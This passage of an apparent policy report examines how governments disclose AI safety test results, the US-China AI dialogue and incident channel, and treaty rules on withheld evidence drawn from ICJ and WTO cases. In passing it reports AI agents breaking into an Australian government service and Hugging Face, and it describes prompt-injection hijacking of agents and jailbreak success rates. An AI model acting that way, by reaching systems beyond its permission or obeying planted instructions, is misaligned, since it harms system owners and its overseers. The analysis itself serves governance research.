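Finally, private companies hold much of the evidence. The Soviet government owned the laboratory at Sverdlovsk, while an American president may have to ask a company what happened in its own tests. Laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would all have to carry out parts of an agreement that only governments had signed, and each has secrets to protect. Saddam Hussein had trouble getting his officials to cooperate even after ordering them to, so a government with little legal power over its AI companies could fail to deliver an honest report even if it wanted to. Its rivals might learn more from the companies' employees, who can change jobs and talk to journalists more freely than workers at a closed military laboratory could.

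## What governments have disclosed about AI safety so far

By December 2026, no government was publicly known to have given a rival the results of a safety test on one of its own country's models. The US and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Public bodies in several countries had published test results, but many of the tests were on models built abroad.

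### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement. In these, the US said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round under President Biden, although he and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

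According to Lim and Kok, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalize it. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw such talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may have been a good argument in Washington for the talks, but it would also have given any Chinese official who read it a reason to say less at them.

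On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion at these trade talks as the first round of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

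After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it AI and expected the exchange "in November 2026". Neither government mentioned the safety of its own models.

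It isn't clear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the governments still hadn't announced a separate date for the talks. The leaders met on 19 November. The Chinese foreign ministry said that both had called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI round since then.

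The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A rival would find compliance very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved a machine's choice in two seconds, and the governments haven't said which operations count as major. The understanding is therefore cheap talk, though it may carry some information, since neither country would want a machine to start a war by mistake.

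Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would mean sharing methods, which is easier than sharing results, but it could still make it easier to interpret what a government later leaves out. If China knew which tests American officials normally run, it would know which results to ask about. But only Bessent has described this part of the agenda, and China's public summary didn't mention it.

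Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems realistic. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US also tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous".

### An alert channel without a trigger

The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, which incidents they must report, or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

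American and Chinese officials could interpret the same AI incident very differently. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. In July, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. American officials might say that neither incident concerned China, while Chinese officials could reply that the same fault might have sent the agents to a server in Shanghai.

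Until two states agree on what to report, a lack of reports will reveal little about either of them. Suppose state B thinks state A is equally likely to report every serious incident or none. If A has an average of two such incidents a year, occurring at random, an honest A would have nothing to report in only about 14 per cent of years. One year without reports should cut B's estimate of the chance that A is honest from 50 to 12 per cent. If serious incidents happen only once in ten years on average, an honest A would also report nothing in nearly every year, and B's estimate should fall only to about 48 per cent. B can't tell which estimate to use unless it knows roughly how common incidents are, and that depends on what counts as one.

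The timing of an alert also affects whether B believes it. Suppose B's engineers find A's AI agents inside a power company's network, and A then calls to say it was an accident. A state that had attacked on purpose would say the same. A's call is much more convincing if it comes before B has noticed anything and includes instructions for shutting the agents out, because a deliberate attacker would be ruining its own attack. However, such a call also reveals what A's model can do and which defenses it got through, so A might hesitate long enough to lose most of the benefit of calling.

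Companies add to the delay because OpenAI's staff, for example, would probably know about a fault in an OpenAI model before anyone in the American government did. Yet Lim and Kok note that the plan has no visible role for the private sector. They recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent in a military network might fall under both arrangements, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

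Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok quote, is more hopeful. He argues that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. This is plausible for accidents that could lead to mistaken retaliation, since both sides would lose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Using the channel regularly for small matters would also give each side some idea of how often the other has incidents.

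### American tests of American and Chinese models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Under such a framework, the government learns the test results, but a rival can't check anything. Although the administration won't say which tests are involved, China can infer that the US government probably holds more results than it used to. So far officials seem to be withholding nearly all of them.

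American officials used to be more open. In December 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and its British counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. In January 2025 the American institute described how attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails. It also published an unflattering result about an American product, reporting that new attacks raised the success rate against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11 to 81 per cent.

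CAISI's best-known report on Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The intended readers were evidently customers and other governments that might choose between American and Chinese products.

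DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so Chinese researchers could rerun at least the tests that CAISI took from public sources. They would have more trouble checking the report's figures for the closed American models, which served mainly as a flattering comparison.

CAISI seems to publish less bad news about American models than about Chinese ones, but national loyalty may not be the main reason. CAISI can download a Chinese model without permission, but it tests unreleased American models with the developers' cooperation, and a developer that disliked the published results could stop cooperating. A fair comparison would need Chinese and American models that were equally open, about equally capable and tested at the same time. The DeepSeek report included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which isn't enough to settle the question.

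In June 2026, Hsiao described an order to stop publishing capability reports. The order makes the comparison even harder. If it applies to every model, CAISI will publish less about both countries, but if officials make exceptions for reports that embarrass China, the imbalance will grow.

### What Chinese bodies publish

China has published a good deal about how developers should manage AI risks. A state standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists dangers and countermeasures without any test results, so a rival can learn from it what worries Chinese officials but very little about particular models.

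The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line, which serves as a warning, and a red line, beyond which the risk is unacceptable. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

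The laboratory acknowledged some danger in Chinese models, and a rival could rerun many of the tests on those with public weights. But the admission probably did the laboratory little harm, because foreign models got similar ratings and readers had no particular reason to think worse of the Chinese ones. A state that wants credit for openness without losing ground to its competitors may find it convenient to report on domestic and foreign models together.

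Much more testing happens without public results. To offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and reach a pass rate of at least 90 per cent on the sampled answers. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores.

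Registration therefore works like a certificate. A foreign government can infer that a service met the standard, but not whether it scored 91 per cent or 99. A rival also learns little about what it most wants to know, because many of the questions are about banned political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could answer them all acceptably and still be good at breaking into networks. The rules don't cover models that companies or the army use only internally.

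Chinese ministries have hinted at more serious worries. When they proposed new export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, they said one aim was to address the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This statement could be based on alarming tests or a reading of foreign research, or it could be a convenient reason for controls they wanted anyway, and an American analyst can't tell which without the evidence.

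### Britain, the joint tests and the Hiroshima Process

Britain's AISI has published some of the most detailed government results, such as its cyber-range report, but it mostly reports on models built by foreign companies, so a bad result embarrasses Britain much less than it would the country whose company made the model. AISI's record shows that a government can publish alarming results and keep getting access to models, at least most of the time. It is weaker evidence of how Britain would behave if it had a leading model of its own to protect. AISI's own accident in July 2026 is closer to that case, and the institute did disclose that failure.

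Allied institutes have also tested models together. The international network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, and a later one tested models in ten languages. The institutes mainly wanted to learn why different testers get different results from the same model. Because both exercises used models with public weights, China could repeat much of the work without joining the network. Using public models also limits what the exercises reveal, since no member had to show the others a secret model or a result it would have preferred to hide.

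The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a system for companies to report on how they follow the code. It published the first 20 reports that April. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic contributed, but no leading Chinese developer did.

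Companies write the Hiroshima reports, which governments designed, by answering a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD doesn't audit the answers. A rival could confirm that a company has published a policy mentioned in its report, but not that staff follow the policy. Unlike most government disclosures, the reports all use the same questions, so a reader can see when a company describes its tests for biological risks one year and leaves them out the next.

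| Disclosure | Who reports | Whose models | Who can read it | Whether a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Both governments | None in particular | Everyone sees short summaries | No results to check |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Companies | Mainly American | The US government | No |
| Test of o1, 2024 | US and British institutes | American | Everyone | Partly, using the released version |
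| CAISI's DeepSeek report, 2025 | The US government | Chinese, with American ones for comparison | Everyone | Largely for the Chinese models |
| AISI's reports | The British government | Mostly American, some Chinese | Everyone | Better for open-weight models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, 2025 | A state-backed laboratory | Chinese and foreign | Everyone | Partly |
| Chinese registration | Companies | Those offered to the Chinese public | The regulator, which publishes a list of names | Only that a service is registered |
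| First joint tests | Allied institutes | Open-weight | Everyone | Largely |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies | Their own | Everyone | Very little |

### How little a silence says

When nearly every state is silent, one state's silence is weak evidence about its results. Suppose state B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that state A has a bad result. If states with bad results stay silent 99 per cent of the time and states with good ones 95 per cent, A's silence should raise B's estimate only to 31 per cent. If states with good results began to publish 60 per cent of the time, the same silence would raise it to 51 per cent. Governments seem to be much closer to the first case. American officials therefore have little reason to treat China's missing test results as an admission of bad ones, since the US doesn't send China its results either.

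A change in disclosure habits might be more informative. The HMOs that stopped publishing quality scores tended to be the worse ones. In 2024 the US published the kind of capability results that it now seems unwilling to publish. But leading models have since become much better at hacking, so the same kind of report may now reveal more of military value. China could reasonably conclude that American officials consider capability reports more sensitive than before, but not that any particular model failed a test.

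### Other countries' failures

Governments seem more willing to publicize a rival's failures than their own. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and China called the accusation groundless. China's intelligence chief named two American models as threats to his country's infrastructure. Neither accusation was a safety test that an outsider could rerun. CAISI's DeepSeek report was far better evidence because it gave numbers for models that anyone can download.

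Disclosure theory implies that if the US wants other countries to rate a Chinese model as low as possible, it will publish bad results about that model and hide good ones, so readers should take American silence about the model as mildly good news. In the earlier example, where B thought there was a 75 per cent chance that A had tested and rated A's silence at 1/3, the same calculation in reverse gives an unmentioned Chinese model a rating of 2/3. This assumes that publication is free and that American officials want only to lower the model's rating. They might also exaggerate a Chinese model's abilities in order to win money for their own programs, which would make their silence harder to interpret.

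The record can't show how much of the imbalance comes from motives like these, because only a handful of governments can test leading models, the US and China make most of those models, and policy changes quickly. AISI lost access to new American models and apparently regained it within about two months, so a study covering September would have given a misleading picture of how open the two countries are. No government is publicly known to have been caught hiding an AI safety test from a rival, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often concealment is discovered or how a rival would punish it.

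The public record also leaves out confidential exchanges. American and Chinese officials may have shared results in private, and a well-run incident channel might never appear in the news, so outsiders could hardly tell it from one that nobody used. Both governments could show whether they used such a channel, without revealing any details, by publishing the number of alerts they sent each year.

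## Treaty rules on silence and on the form of reports

The US and China could make a missing safety result easier to interpret by agreeing on what each must report. With a reporting template, B would know which results should exist, and with a duty to test, A could not excuse a missing result by claiming not to know it. An adverse-inference rule would establish in advance that B may treat a blank field as a bad result. International courts and trade bodies already have rules about withheld evidence, but those rules allow adverse inferences much less readily than the unraveling argument does.

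### The price of counting a blank as zero

In the earlier example, 75 per cent of states have tested, publishing is free, and B rates a silent state at 1/3. If a treaty requires B to rate silent states at 0 instead, every tested state with a result above 0 reports, but B undervalues the untested 25 per cent by 0.5 on average.

B could work out that a blank now means an untested state of average safety, but the treaty requires B to treat the state as if its safety were 0. If B went back to rating blanks at 0.5, tested states below 0.5 would stop reporting. The rule therefore works only while B is willing to rate untested states unfairly low.

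Now suppose that publishing lowers each state's payoff by 0.2 because the test log would help a rival's army. Without the rule, tested states publish only if they are above 0.56, and the rule lowers that threshold to 0.2.

| | Free, no rule | Free, blank counts as 0 | Cost of 0.2, no rule | Cost of 0.2, blank counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested states that report | 67% | 100% | 44% | 80% |
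| B's rating of a silent state | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| True average of silent states | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Average amount by which B underrates an untested state | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

Before the rule, an honest state at 0.3 kept its secrets and got a rating of 0.36. Under the rule, it can publish and end up with 0.1 after losing 0.2, or stay silent and get 0. States with more valuable secrets fare worse. A state at 0.6 that would lose 0.7 by publishing does better to stay silent and accept a rating of 0, so B has to treat a fairly safe state as if it were the most dangerous kind.

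The rule also gives untested states a strong reason to test. If publishing is free, a state can expect a rating of 0.5 from testing and reporting, compared with 0 for a blank, so it will pay for any test that costs less than 0.5. If publishing costs 0.2, it will pay for any test that costs less than 0.32. A duty to disclose can discourage testing, and this incentive counteracts that effect. A separate duty to test would be most useful where a state would rather accept a low rating than pay for the test. Some states will lack the staff or equipment to comply, and the treaty would punish them for being poor unless it offered them help.

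A harsher rule also makes lying more attractive. Suppose that a false report of perfect safety would earn A a rating of 1 if B believed it, and that A's payoff would be −4 if the lie were exposed. An exposure probability of 14 per cent is enough to deter the lie when silence is worth 1/3, but 20 per cent is needed when silence is worth 0. An adverse-inference rule could therefore do harm if B can't check the resulting reports.

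### What international judges infer from withheld evidence

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for mines in its waters that damaged two British warships and killed some of their crew in 1946. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, and Albania said it had known nothing about them.

The Court said that a state harmed inside another's territory often can't get direct proof, so it should be able to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But Albania's control of the waters neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. Any inference had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

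The case against Albania was based on its silence and on strong physical evidence. Albania had protested about British ships but not about the minefield, had given no warning even when it must have known the mines were there, and had held no inquiry. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout point on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it. The Court decided by eleven votes to five that Albania was responsible.

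Britain withheld evidence in the same case. The Court asked for the warships' orders, which might have shown that the ships were spying on Albania's coastal defenses. Britain cited naval secrecy, and its witnesses refused to answer questions about the orders. The Court did not hold this against Britain and judged the voyage by what the ships had done. A state that withheld an AI test log could hope for similar treatment, although B would rarely know so clearly what the model had done.

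The International Court of Justice (2007) faced the problem again when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Serbia had supplied records of its Supreme Defense Council with some sections blacked out. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's legal representative said his team had asked the Court to order full disclosure, but the Court replied that it already had enough evidence. The Court's vice-president dissented, arguing that it should have demanded unedited copies or, failing that, drawn inferences more freely.

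The "reasonable doubt" standard would be very hard to meet with silence alone. In the threshold model, if 75 per cent of states have tested, half of the silent ones are hiding a result. For B to be 95 per cent sure that A was hiding a result, the probability that A had tested would have to be 99.75 per cent. Even then, B would have shown only that A was hiding a poor result, which would not necessarily break any treaty.

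### Trade panels and "facts available"

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further in principle. In 1999 its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled on Brazil's complaint that Canada was subsidizing aircraft exports. The panel that first heard the case had asked Canada for the terms on which its export credit agency had financed a particular sale, and Canada had refused.

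The Appellate Body rejected two excuses Canada gave for not answering the panel's questions. Canada argued that it didn't have to answer until Brazil had made a basic case. The Appellate Body replied that states have a duty to answer a panel's questions and can't decide for themselves whether their opponent's case is good enough. Canada also said the panel's procedures wouldn't protect commercial secrets, but Canada had proposed those procedures itself, the panel had made only one change to them, and Canada had since asked for the same ones on appeal.

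Even so, Canada's silence did not hurt its case on this point. The panel had declined to infer that the missing terms were incriminating, partly because Brazil had not tried to show that the financing was cheaper than a commercial loan. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but the panel had been free not to. It also stressed that an adverse inference is a reasonable conclusion from the facts, not a punishment. A treaty that always counted a blank as 0 would be closer to a punishment, since it would apply even when B thought the silence was innocent.

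Annex V of the WTO's subsidy rules is firmer. Under it, panels should draw adverse inferences when a party fails to cooperate, after considering advice on whether the requests for information were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to comply. But this rule is part of a 60-day fact-finding procedure that the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body has to start. *Procedures Under Annex V to the SCM Agreement* (2017) describes a dispute in which the procedure never took place and the European Union challenged its absence on appeal. An AI treaty would be safer if the duty to report began on a fixed date.

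WTO panels have rarely drawn adverse inferences, although the threat of one can pressure a government. National officials use a related power far more often in anti-dumping cases, where they investigate whether foreign companies are selling goods too cheaply. If a company doesn't supply the necessary information, officials may base their decision on the "facts available", which can include accusations by its competitors in the importing country.

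The WTO's anti-dumping rules limit this power in ways that the drafters of an AI treaty could copy. Investigators should specify in detail what they want and warn the company what will happen if it doesn't answer. If the company did its best, they can't disregard its information just because it is imperfect, although they needn't use figures that they can't verify. If they reject an answer, they have to tell the company why and give it a chance to explain. They should also check substitute information against independent sources where practicable.

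A panel applied the first of these limits in a case between South Korea and the United States. Hyundai Steel had repeatedly told the US Commerce Department that it had trouble reporting some of its sales in the required form. The department gave it no useful guidance and then used other facts in place of the missing information. The panel found that the department had broken the rules by not properly specifying what it needed. If B asks A for "all relevant safety results", A will similarly have a good excuse for whatever it leaves out.

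| Rule | What has to come first | What the decision-maker may conclude from silence |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, 1949 | Other evidence, where one state controls the territory | A disputed fact, if the evidence as a whole leaves no reasonable doubt |
| WTO panels in general | A request for information | Whatever the whole record reasonably supports, at the panel's discretion |
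| Annex V of the subsidy rules | A special procedure, with evidence from the complaining state | The panel should draw adverse inferences |
| Anti-dumping rules | A detailed request and a warning | Investigators fill the gap from other sources, which may hurt the silent company |

None of these rules automatically treats a blank as the worst possible result. The American version, known as "adverse facts available", comes closest, and other countries have often complained that the US uses it to raise tariffs. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, the Appellate Body found that the US applied it as a general norm but didn't decide whether the norm was lawful. South Korea later failed to prove that the US had an unwritten policy of choosing the most adverse facts, as Blenkinsop and Farge (2021) reported in *U.S. appeals WTO decision in South Korea trade dispute, official says*.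 Canada did better in a case about paper, in which a panel broadly found that the US had an improper practice of applying adverse facts when it discovered subsidies that companies hadn't reported (Inside U.S. Trade, *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada*).

In anti-dumping cases, the importing government asks the questions and decides what a missing answer means, and its domestic industry benefits from a harsh decision. B would be in the same position if it alone decided what the blanks in A's report mean.

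### Templates and how to evade them

The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a model report on each of their most capable models. The company describes the model, how it assessed the risks, what it did to reduce them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Regulators can compare such reports more easily than documents that each company designs for itself. But companies have considerable control over the tests and explain their decisions in their own words. The public gets a summary at most, so a rival government would see little. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, the systems a rival would worry about most.

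The Canadian institute's 2026 principles give more guidance on how to describe a test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to explain exactly how they calculated a score. If another AI model marked the answers, they should give its version and instructions and say how far people checked its work. When the questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators should still explain how they wrote and validated them, perhaps with harmless invented examples. B could then judge whether a test was serious without seeing the questions.

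A template is easiest to evade where its fields are vague. A state can answer "Describe the limitations of the test" with a paragraph that would be true of any test. A better field would require a number, a date or a choice from a short list. The form should also distinguish "not tested", "tested and withheld" and "does not apply", which would otherwise all appear as blanks.

A state can also choose favorable test conditions. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that scores 83 on a set of 100 questions. Evaluators who repeated the test with similar questions should expect a score between about 74 and 89. A model whose true rate of refusing harmful requests is 83 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of refusing 87 or more in a fresh set of 100. If A tries five sets and reports only the best, the chance of reporting such a score rises to 62 per cent. Requiring a margin of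 error wouldn't prevent this. The form would have to require the results of every run, or a neutral examiner could draw the questions at random once A had fixed the version of the model. The treaty should also fix the computing time and tools.

National-security exemptions are harder to deal with because some claims will be genuine. Suppose every state has tested, and 20 per cent have secrets so valuable that they would never publish. If B can't tell which states these are, the calculation is the same as for uncertain testing. About 45 per cent of all states will claim the exemption, and 55 per cent of the claims will come from states that are only hiding a bad result. B will therefore underrate the states with real secrets. Limiting each state to two exemptions would reduce the number of blanks, but a state without real secrets would use them on its two worst results.

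The Canadian institute considers a template from the American institute, CAISI, useful, but warns that templates that are too rigid could encourage evaluators to game them or hold back better methods. That is reasonable advice for evaluators who mostly want to inform their readers. Rival states would probably need a stricter form, because any flexibility also helps a state that wants to mislead. They could agree on a fixed set of numerical fields and leave the rest of the report open.

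### What proposed AI agreements would make states report

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states exchange the results of model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. The exchange would begin among signatories of an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These states could start with joint exercises and later share the exact prompts if they came to trust each other.

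If A has already told B about a fault, B has more reason to believe A when A later blames an incident on that fault. This could make alerts through the incident channel between the US and China more convincing.

The exchange would be voluntary, and a state could stop participating to protest another's behavior. This makes joining easier, but it also means that a state breaks no rule by leaving an item blank. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the US during its invasion of Ukraine, so voluntary exchanges can continue even when relations are very bad. But a missile launch is a well-defined event that the other side can often observe, whereas a state decides which AI tests to run and which results to mention.

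*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of a much stricter treaty, led by the US and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, and governments would use supply-chain records, intelligence and whistleblowers to find missing ones.

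These limits are far easier to put in a template than a safety level, because the main fields are counts of chips and operations. B also wouldn't have to guess what a missing test result meant, since an undeclared data center would break the treaty whatever its models could do. But the figures are little help in judging whether a permitted model is safe. A state could also use the allowance for small groups of chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The allowance is a serious gap for runs that need approval, but a much smaller one for banned runs unless a state can combine many secret sites.

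Records of chip use could also help a state prove that it hasn't done something. Scher and Thiergart describe data centers that would register their work and let inspectors rerun part of it. The operator would try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. This method would work much less well for showing that A hadn't run a safety test. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work that 10,000 chips do in 30 days. The remaining 1 per cent is 72,000 chip-hours. A test with 400 attempts, each using eight chips for an hour, takes only 3,200 chip-hours, so A could have run it more than 20 times.

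| Proposal or template | Vague fields | Chosen test conditions | Ways to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Companies justify risks in their own words | Companies have a good deal of say | Only a summary is public, and purely military systems are outside the law |
| Canadian principles | A list of topics, with no fixed form | Evaluators state their conditions but can choose them | Dangerous questions and methods stay private |
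| Shoker and colleagues' exchange | No fixed form | States decide what to test | Any state can stop |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Few, since the main limits are numbers | Not central, since it limits computation | Small groups of chips need no monitoring |

### Who would apply the rule

The US and China are unlikely to let a court decide what a missing AI test means. Even an established court may be unable to rule, because a powerful member can disable it. In December 2019, after the US had blocked new appointments, the WTO's Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear cases. When the US appealed against the WTO panel ruling in its tariff dispute with South Korea in 2021, the dispute was therefore left unresolved, according to antidumping.vn's *US appeals WTO panel report on S Korea over tariffs*.

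Two states can still agree in writing on what each may do if the other leaves a field blank. The response could escalate in steps. A might have 30 days to explain a first blank. If the explanation was poor, B could pause one benefit connected with the missing test, and only repeated refusals would count as a zero. A blank about biological weapons should affect only B's view of that danger. Limits like these might have helped with Iraq, where analysts came to treat nearly every denial as further evidence of guilt.

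The rating for a blank also needn't be 0. In the earlier agreement with a pass mark of 0.4, a rating of 0.3 is enough to make an untested system fail, and it undervalues untested states by 0.2 on average instead of 0.5. Tested states below 0.3 would stay silent, but they would have failed anyway. The smaller error matters if B also uses the rating for other decisions, such as how strongly to defend itself. B would also find it easier to keep to a rating of 0.3, because it is closer to what B believes.

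### Why a state with secrets would join

In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 0.2, a state that doesn't yet know whether it will have a result is worse off by about 0.19 on average if blanks are counted as 0. The treaty's other benefits would have to be worth more than that for it to join. B therefore shouldn't assume that a state which refuses to join has a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues would pressure states outside their treaty by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This might work on countries that depend on imports, but it would do little to persuade the US or China, since the plan depends on those two leading it and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the political will doesn't exist yet.

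Confidential annexes would reduce the loss from joining, because A could publish a short result and show the log only to examiners whom both sides accept. If this cut the disclosure cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the average loss would fall from 0.19 to about 0.10. Almost all of the remaining loss would come from the chance of having no result when a report was due, which help with testing could reduce. The dispute over Canadian aircraft suggests a further clause. Once a state has accepted the rules for protecting secrets, it shouldn't be able to withhold a result because it finds those rules inadequate.

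Examiners would also have to make sure they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the secure test match those the state actually uses. Without that check, A could submit a safer model and fill in every field honestly.

### When the tests go out of date

A fixed list of tests can quickly become useless. If a treaty signed in the summer of 2026 had required only the easier of AISI's two simulated attacks, by December that test would no longer have distinguished the strongest models from weaker ones. The Canadian institute calls this problem saturation. Limits on computation also become outdated. Scher and colleagues would allow their thresholds to change after the treaty takes effect, and would put many details in annexes.

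Revising the form periodically gives states another way to hide bad results. If both states must approve every change, A can veto a new test that it expects to fail. The form will then have no field for that result, so B will not see a blank. A treaty could instead let neutral examiners replace a fixed number of tests every six months and allow each state to block only one. B would then see A's veto, but A might have used it either to hide a fault or to protect a military secret.
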